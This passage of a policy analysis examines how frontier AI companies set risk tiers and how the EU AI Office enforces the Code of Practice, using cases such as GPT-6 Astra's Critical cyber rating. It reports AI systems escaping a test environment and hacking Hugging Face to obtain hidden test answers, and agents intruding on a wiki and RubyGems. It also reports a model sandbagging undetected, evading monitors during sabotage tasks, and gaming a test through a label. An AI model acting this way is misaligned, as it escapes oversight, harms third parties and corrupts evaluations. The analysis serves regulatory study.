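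| Google DeepMind | One level, at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level | A response plan and a review of safeguards before release |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Tests of how often the model refuses | Release only if the model stays below the limit |
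| Anthropic | Cyber tiers in the compliance framework; no formal cyber threshold in the voluntary policy of May 2025 | Evaluation of the model's capabilities against the tiers | Mitigations set out in the compliance framework |

OpenAI's summary is the most detailed. Its top two tiers closely follow the wording of the High and Critical thresholds in the voluntary policy, which also specifies what each threshold triggers.

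| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | No specific safeguards under the voluntary policy |
| 2 (High) | Remove bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before external release or large-scale internal use |
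| 3 (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has reached one of these tiers. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but it has not published a complete set of these scores for cyber offence. Some tests can rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert testing. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

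The eight-hour hacking tier in METR's template is more precise than OpenAI's wording, and an outsider with the tasks and access to the model could check whether the model reaches it. OpenAI's wording covers more kinds of attack, but competent evaluators could disagree about whether a target was "hardened" or whether three systems counted as "many".

xAI's limit is the easiest of the four to check, but it measures the model's behaviour and not its capability. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted requests and so passes. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would get at least one answer with a probability of about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer might be useless, but a low answer rate does not show how dangerous the model would be if its refusals failed. Under Measure 4.1, xAI needs a capability tier for cyber offence as well.

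Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its level by risk, because the level depends on additional expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe scale". In these documents, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not state what probability of a catastrophe they would consider unacceptable. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion only describe the size of the harm. A company could use the same figures whether it tolerated such an incident once a decade or once in a million years.

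### Gaps in the other specified risks

OpenAI's summary has no tier table for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. Under that heading, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" needs further research but does not define one. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing an approach for manipulation. Its full Framework may contain a tier for manipulation. If it does not, OpenAI falls short of Measure 4.1.

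OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is reasonable as a point about safeguards, because a propaganda campaign may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, and testing messages individually would miss it. But the Code requires both monitoring and tiers, and allows no exception for the four specified risks.

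OpenAI used to have such a tier. The first version of its voluntary policy rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, according to the old wording quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached "medium" in this category. The third draft of the Code, published a month before OpenAI dropped the category, had listed harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk. When OpenAI later signed the Code, it therefore agreed to assess a risk it had recently stopped tracking.

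Other companies have gone further. Google DeepMind added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that can cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's compliance framework includes tiers for all four specified risks.

OpenAI's coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is also uneven. Tier 2 concerns novices who create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 concerns experts who develop highly dangerous new threats, or a model that can produce a biological threat without human help. Neither tier mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. These are good reasons to expect less danger from a model,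 but the Code requires providers to assess a risk that includes nuclear and radiological attacks.

For loss of control, OpenAI has three tiers based on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive and whether it might take unauthorised action. It calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. xAI's published limit for this risk is again a behavioural score. A model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This standard is lenient, because a model that lied in 45% of cases would pass.

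### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber offence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines Critical in essentially the same way as OpenAI did in April 2025, so the company did not change the threshold as the model approached it.

OpenAI based the rating partly on two long tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

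The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower rating, since the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. It chose the higher rating, which is good evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own tiers cautiously. However, OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because the Critical rating delayed the release but did not prevent it.

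| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July Hugging Face incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and began pausing Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the voluntary policy |
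| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's voluntary policy required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring for Astra. It paused activities that did not yet comply and continued other work under the new controls.

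OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the policy, which required a halt only until the company had specified the necessary standards. But its announcements describe measures for Astra without setting out a general Critical standard for judging them. OpenAI both defined the condition for ending the halt and decided when it had been met, so the policy constrained the company less than the word "halt" suggests.

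OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's reasoning and actions during training. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented these measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

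Before the release, OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders wider access later.

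On tests that asked for working demonstrations of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings available only to vetted defenders. Much of the remaining risk therefore depends on how well OpenAI checks those defenders and protects their accounts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitoring may miss misaligned behaviour or intervene only after a harmful action.

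OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group had a full Safeguards Report, but OpenAI published only a summary, which shows the safeguards it chose and leaves out details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason for some secrecy, but outsiders therefore cannot fully check OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were enough.

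### Whether Astra leaves a tier unreached

Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that a provider's models have not reached. In OpenAI's public summary, the highest tier for cyber offence is Tier 3, and its definition matches the Critical threshold. Astra meets that threshold, so the summary has no cyber tier above the one Astra has reached. OpenAI wrote the summary in May 2026, before Astra's rating, and does not appear to have published a later version.

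This does not prove that OpenAI has broken the Code, because its confidential Framework may already have a fourth tier. But OpenAI promises in the summary to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update, and a new top tier for cyber offence would surely be material. If there is no such tier, OpenAI's Framework has no criterion for when a successor to Astra needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI cannot give the AI Office a meaningful forecast of when its models will reach the next cyber tier.

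The system card also leaves unclear whether Astra meets Tier 2 for loss of control. In OpenAI's summary, a Tier 2 model can do the work of a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. That is less than the reliable evasion described in Tier 2, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in other alignment tests. The card's preparedness ratings do not show whether Astra meets the tier, because they cover biological and chemical risk, cyber offence and AI self-improvement, but not loss of control as a whole.

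### Biological tests with published thresholds

OpenAI publishes more figures for biological risk than for cyber offence. It ran four tests to decide whether Astra reached the High threshold, with pass marks based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
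| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds if refusals count as successes, but only two otherwise. OpenAI used the more cautious method and treated the model as High. Because OpenAI published the figures as well as the rating, readers can see that the tacit-knowledge result depended on this choice.

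The threshold for Critical is much less certain. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new, and Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four. In one test, Astra predicted how well viruses used in gene therapy would assemble, and scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In another, it predicted which bat coronaviruses could enter mammalian cells, and scored 0.42 against 0.75. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the thresholds for the three new tests, and wrote that setting them was difficult.

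OpenAI also retired two earlier Critical tests. In one, some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software how many correct answers to expect. Astra scored far below the old thresholds on both tests, so retiring them did not lower its rating. But a company can change what a tier means in practice by replacing the tests, even if the tier's wording stays the same. The AI Office would notice such changes only if the Framework's changelog covered them.

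### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The threshold is relevant to loss of control because models that improve quickly may outpace their safeguards. In version 3.0 of the policy, AI met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

The previous version of the policy also had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. However, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The company had therefore already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the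 threshold.

On 5 November, METR, which had access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observed effects of current ones.

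METR's estimate does not by itself show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR used a narrower set of tasks and a later period. The threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares progress with the 2018–2024 pace. But METR's finding about the August report matters for the Code, because the main evidence the AI Office receives is a provider's own account, and here an outside organisation with internal access reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

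A threshold based on expected effects can give a company time to prepare, which is also why the Code requires forecasts. But Anthropic's threshold fits awkwardly with Measure 4.1, which requires tiers to refer to what a model can do, because the pace of progress at a company also depends on its staff and computing power. In its Framework, Anthropic would need to describe which capabilities would put a particular model in the tier.

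### Tiers and safeguards that changed

In several cases, companies changed a threshold, or the safeguards attached to it, when their models were near it.

| Date | Change | Position of the models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its tracked risks | Recent models had reached "medium" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic exempts more kinds of insider from the thieves its ASL-3 security standard must stop | Eight days later, it releases Claude Opus 4 under that standard |
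| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its voluntary policy | Two weeks earlier, it had called AI R&D-4 hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies what doubling the rate of AI progress means | Seven months later, it says it has met the threshold |

The timing alone does not show that a company weakened a rule to avoid it, because people often notice that a rule is badly worded when they first have to apply it. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. That is probably a higher bar, because researchers who get twice as much work done may not double progress without more computing power for experiments. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, and it later declared that it had met the threshold anyway.

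Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks more like a concession. Its ASL-3 standard, the third level of safeguards, already did not require protection against highly sophisticated, state-influenced insiders. Anthropic extended this exemption to sophisticated insiders in general and described the revision as minor. The threshold stayed the same, but a model that reached it now needed less protection. Under the Code, a provider could likewise weaken the safeguards in its Framework if it recorded the change and could still justify the remaining risk.

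The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), the same blogger criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that, with competitors pressing ahead, blindly following such a principle would not make the world safer. Anthropic also added detailed safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and clarified in April that it remained free to pause.

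The Code limits the effect of this rewrite in Europe. As a signatory, Anthropic must still hold back a model under Measure 4.2 if the risk is unacceptable by Anthropic's own criteria, even if its voluntary policy would allow release. It could try to relax those criteria, but it would have to give the AI Office the revised Framework and its reasons for the change. In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

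### The Signatory Taskforce

In March 2026, the signatories' taskforce discussed harmful manipulation and aggregate forecasts of when providers would reach their risk tiers. Both matter for making tiers more comparable, because companies' tiers are least developed for manipulation and a joint forecast requires some shared understanding of what they are forecasting.

An aggregate forecast may hide the differences between companies' tiers. Suppose Alder expects to reach its 50% hacking tier in March and Birch expects to reach its 70% tier in December. The average would be a date in the summer that matches neither company's forecast and doesn't correspond to any particular level of danger. The forecast would be more useful if each company also estimated when its models would reach a common benchmark, such as METR's eight-hour hacking tasks. They could do this without changing their own tiers.

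The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with "marginal-risk clauses", which allow a provider to consider changing its safety approach if a competitor deploys a more capable and possibly unsafe model. OpenAI's voluntary policy has a section on marginal risk, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

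This is the taskforce's clearest common position on acceptable risk so far. It could stop one company's lax standards from spreading to the others, but it applies only when a company wants to depart from its usual approach. The July meeting also covered how information about how models are used after release could improve risk assessments. There is no public sign that the taskforce has agreed on a common tier or on how much risk is acceptable.

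Companies' documents have become more alike in other ways. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and compares its reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's. The risk categories in OpenAI's public summary closely follow the Code. So far, companies have converged much more on which risks they assess and how they report them than on where they set risk thresholds. A common tier would be easiest to agree on for harmful manipulation, since OpenAI has no published tier for it and Google DeepMind still regards its own as exploratory.

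## Whether the AI Office can check providers' judgements

Outsiders can hardly compare the tiers providers have published, but the AI Office receives every signatory's full Framework and Model Reports, so it could notice that Birch's cyber tier is far laxer than Alder's. To act on this, the Office has to hear of dangerous incidents in time, get accurate answers, test models and know enough to say that a tier is wrong. By early December 2026 it had sent providers several sets of questions, but the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of a model, a request for safeguards, a withdrawal or a fine, and had not publicly challenged any provider's tiers.

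### The year before enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had duties but the AI Office could not compel them to act. The European Commission says the Office received information from providers during that year and held technical dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate risks. It expected to step up these dialogues once its powers began. The dialogues are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any provider changed a tier because of them.

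The Office's weak position was clearest when it wanted to examine a model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU had sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the AI Office would use its new powers to get access if necessary.

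Access has improved since then. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Those tests are useful evidence about cyber risk, but they are not the formal evaluation the Commission would need before it could request safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to their test. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI called the episode a warning about two of the four specified risks, loss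 of control and cyber offence.

The incident tested the reporting rules a few days before enforcement began. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for doing so. The deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
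| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider's first report on an incident can be incomplete. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider then has to send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider has to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action.

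A break-in at another company's production systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI probably had five days to report it to the AI Office. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced the day before that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials did not say when either company had notified them, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

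Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". This is compatible with the earlier statement if "we" means Parliament or the public, because reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. His complaint is a fair criticism of that secrecy, but it does not show that OpenAI failed to inform the AI Office.

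The reporting rules worked reasonably well here, but the case was easy because the hacked company was well known and bound to find out. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. One reason for concern is that the Act defines a reportable incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model escaped from a test but did nothing harmful, the escape could be a very important warning to its developer without clearly triggering the duty to report.

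### Incidents that are harder to classify

Two other cases involving OpenAI became public in September. In the first, OpenAI's agents had spent two months on a disused German-language wiki, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines, but accepts that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

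Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. In The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, published on 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* listed the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. The Commission's confirmation deserves more weight, but without a date it does not show whether OpenAI reported the case promptly or only after researchers had made it public.

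In the second case, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public software registry, in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Independent researchers revealed OpenAI's role on 11 September. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

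A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required one. That may be right, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a provider must report it, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The Commission has not announced that OpenAI broke the law.

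Incident reporting has the same problem as risk tiers. The provider decides whether an incident is serious, and if it decides wrongly, the AI Office may never receive a report it could dispute. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out. The RubyGems case became known because of outside researchers, which is not a dependable way to learn of incidents.

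OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned. Guidance from the AI Office would probably help more than warnings. The Office could, for example, ask signatories to report any unplanned exit from a test environment, even if no one was harmed. It would receive some trivial reports, but it would no longer depend on each company's judgement of what counts as serious.

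### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. This date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Two days later, Borak reported in MLex that more than 30 companies had received requests. Some accounts give 1 September instead, which TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) traces to a midday press briefing where the Commission confirmed the requests.

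Regnier described two sets of questions, one about the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency, including companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He had previously found the Office very cooperative, and he takes the requests as a sign that it expects companies to have used the previous year to prepare their documents.

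The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Regnier said in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports a similar explanation from Henna Virkkunen. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore not have been among the 30, and a company that was left out may already have been cooperating.

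The two companies received requests for information before mid-October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them over the hacking incidents. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about requests for information without naming any company. "Investigation" may suggest a more advanced stage than the Commission has confirmed, since a request for information is the mildest of its formal powers and does not imply a breach.

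In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are sensible questions, and the last one matters to anyone who relies on tests, because a model that hides its reasoning could also hide what it can do. But the topics the Commission has made public are mostly about safeguards and procedure. Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. One of the security questions is whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. None of the published topics covers where a company has set its tiers or why, though the November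 question about risk assessment comes closest. The Office may well have raised tiers in private, but it has given no public sign of what it thinks of them.

Soares reports that Risto Uuk told followers in September that information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. In November, the AI policy non-profit Pour Demain and other organisations wrote to EU leaders asking them to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance on evaluation results and the amount of computation used.

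There is also a dispute about whether the Office can use its powers over models still in testing, as OpenAI's were. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin worried that a provider told to restrict a model could answer that it has already shut that model down and is using another. Pandit would rather see regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and say in advance what safeguards they may demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a problem.

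### Staff, money and advice

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. The Office can also draw on outside help.

| Resource | Size | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation unit | 36 people | Reads providers' reports and evaluates models |
| Contractors | A tender worth about €9 million | Technical help with testing, including tests of AI agents |
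| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advice, and alerts about dangerous models |
| Lead scientific adviser | Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford | Supports scientific work, including model testing |

The chairs who drafted the Code expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. If that is still about right, the unit has two to seven people for each provider, who must cover four kinds of catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to regulate them, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

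In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks. In September, Benifei told Soares that the Office already had the legal powers it needed, but that the Commission had to give it the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

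Whether the Office has enough staff depends on what it is trying to do. Thirty-six people can read the Frameworks of 15 companies closely, compare them and ask probing questions. They could also thoroughly evaluate one or two models, but they could not repeat the main tests on every new model in all four areas, particularly when companies release several models a year. The Office therefore has to choose its cases, as most regulators do, and rely on others for the rest.

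The Scientific Panel provides expertise, but it is advisory and does not replace permanent staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Virkkunen addressed the panel on 9 October about the information requests. The panel's alerts could be valuable for tiers because they do not require proof of a breach.

People who know a company well can also give the Office information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the channels that opened in August. People who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool to report possible violations securely. Companies that build products on a model have their own channel for complaints about its provider. Everybody else can use a complaint tool, but it covers AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying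 model. It does not cover a complaint that the model's cyber tier is too high.

The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for checking tiers. If Birch raised its tier just before a release, an employee who attended the meeting could tell the Office the real reason, which no test of the model would reveal.

### Judging a tier on its merits

Even with complete documents and careful tests of its own, the AI Office would have to decide whether 70% was a reasonable threshold for Birch's tier. It would need to know what a model at 70% could do to a hospital and how much danger is too much. The law doesn't define how much is too much, and the evidence on what models can do is patchy.

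The most direct evidence is GovAI's October 2026 study of biological risk, which finds that the existing rules leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks and what they tell the Office. That makes their results hard to compare, and the choice of baseline alone can greatly change a result. If 40% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, compared with 20% using only an internet search and 35% using the provider's previous model, the provider could accurately report either that the model doubles novices' success rate or that it raises it by a seventh.

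GovAI also found that providers concentrate on the version of a model they sell to the general public. They pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which vetted customers get a model with fewer restrictions. GPT-6 Astra's hacking results were far higher with the settings for vetted defenders, so an assessment that covered only the public version would miss most of what the model can do in practice.

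The study's third criticism is that the Office can see little of how companies watch for new biological dangers and respond to them, before or after a model's release. The study, whose authors include biosecurity specialists, makes nine recommendations. Under these, companies would report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological work, show how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and name the response that each capability threshold triggers. Companies could do much of this now, but some of it depends on new guidance or a revised Code.

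A standard format would make a lenient tier easier to spot, although it would not show what the right tier is. It would also require little extra work, since the Office already receives the reports and a common baseline would save its small staff from converting one company's figures into another's. This seems a better first step than re-running every provider's tests.

Public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, are of limited use for checking providers' judgements. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code, and checked the sorting against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the Code concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned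 its general unreliability, which left about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, which are the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, none of which was designed to detect catastrophic risks, and left out those for coding. Developers have specialised tests for catastrophic risks, including the hacking and virology tests that OpenAI used on Astra. The study therefore shows that the AI Office cannot judge a tier by looking up a model's scores on familiar public benchmarks, and that it needs either the providers' own tests or its own. It does not show that loss of control cannot be tested. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data and make the model look more capable than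 it is.

### External evaluators

The Code partly makes up for the Office's small staff by having outside evaluators test most models. Under Appendix 3.5, these evaluators must know the relevant field, such as virology or network security, and have the skill and experience to test AI models. They must also have suitable information security, agree to protect any business secrets they see, and be independent of the provider in their finances, management and conclusions.

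The provider must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and resources for the job. It may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or the model's responses, without their permission. Otherwise it could learn their methods and train its next model to do well on their tests.

These conditions are fairly strict as written, but the provider decides which evaluators meet them. If it decides that none do, it may go ahead without external evaluators. The Office has begun to limit this discretion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part and suggested changes, including to the criteria for financial and management independence.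 The Office says the proposal is its current view and may change.

Financial independence is a problem in such a small field. A testing company might earn half its income from each of two large clients, and would then hesitate to give either a damaging report. Public scores for evaluators would let the Office see that pressure, though they would not remove it. They would also make it harder for a provider to claim that it had found no qualified evaluator when several had good scores.

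The supply of outside evaluators may be the tighter limit. If 10 providers each release one model and need outside tests for all four specified risks, they need 40 evaluations, some of which require people who understand pathogens or military-grade hacking. The Office selected only 20 organisations for its workshop. Other competent evaluators surely exist, and one organisation can test several models, but the Office cannot assume that outside testing will expand as fast as the number of models.

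### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a provider develops its models or uses them internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during that kind of internal work. In November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop, planned for January 2027, on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators extended, employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

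An embedded evaluator could check what the Office now has to take on trust. She could read the records of incidents the company did not consider serious, see whether monitoring alarms had gone off, and ask researchers whether they believed the figures in the Model Report. METR's work with internal data at Anthropic suggests what such access can achieve.

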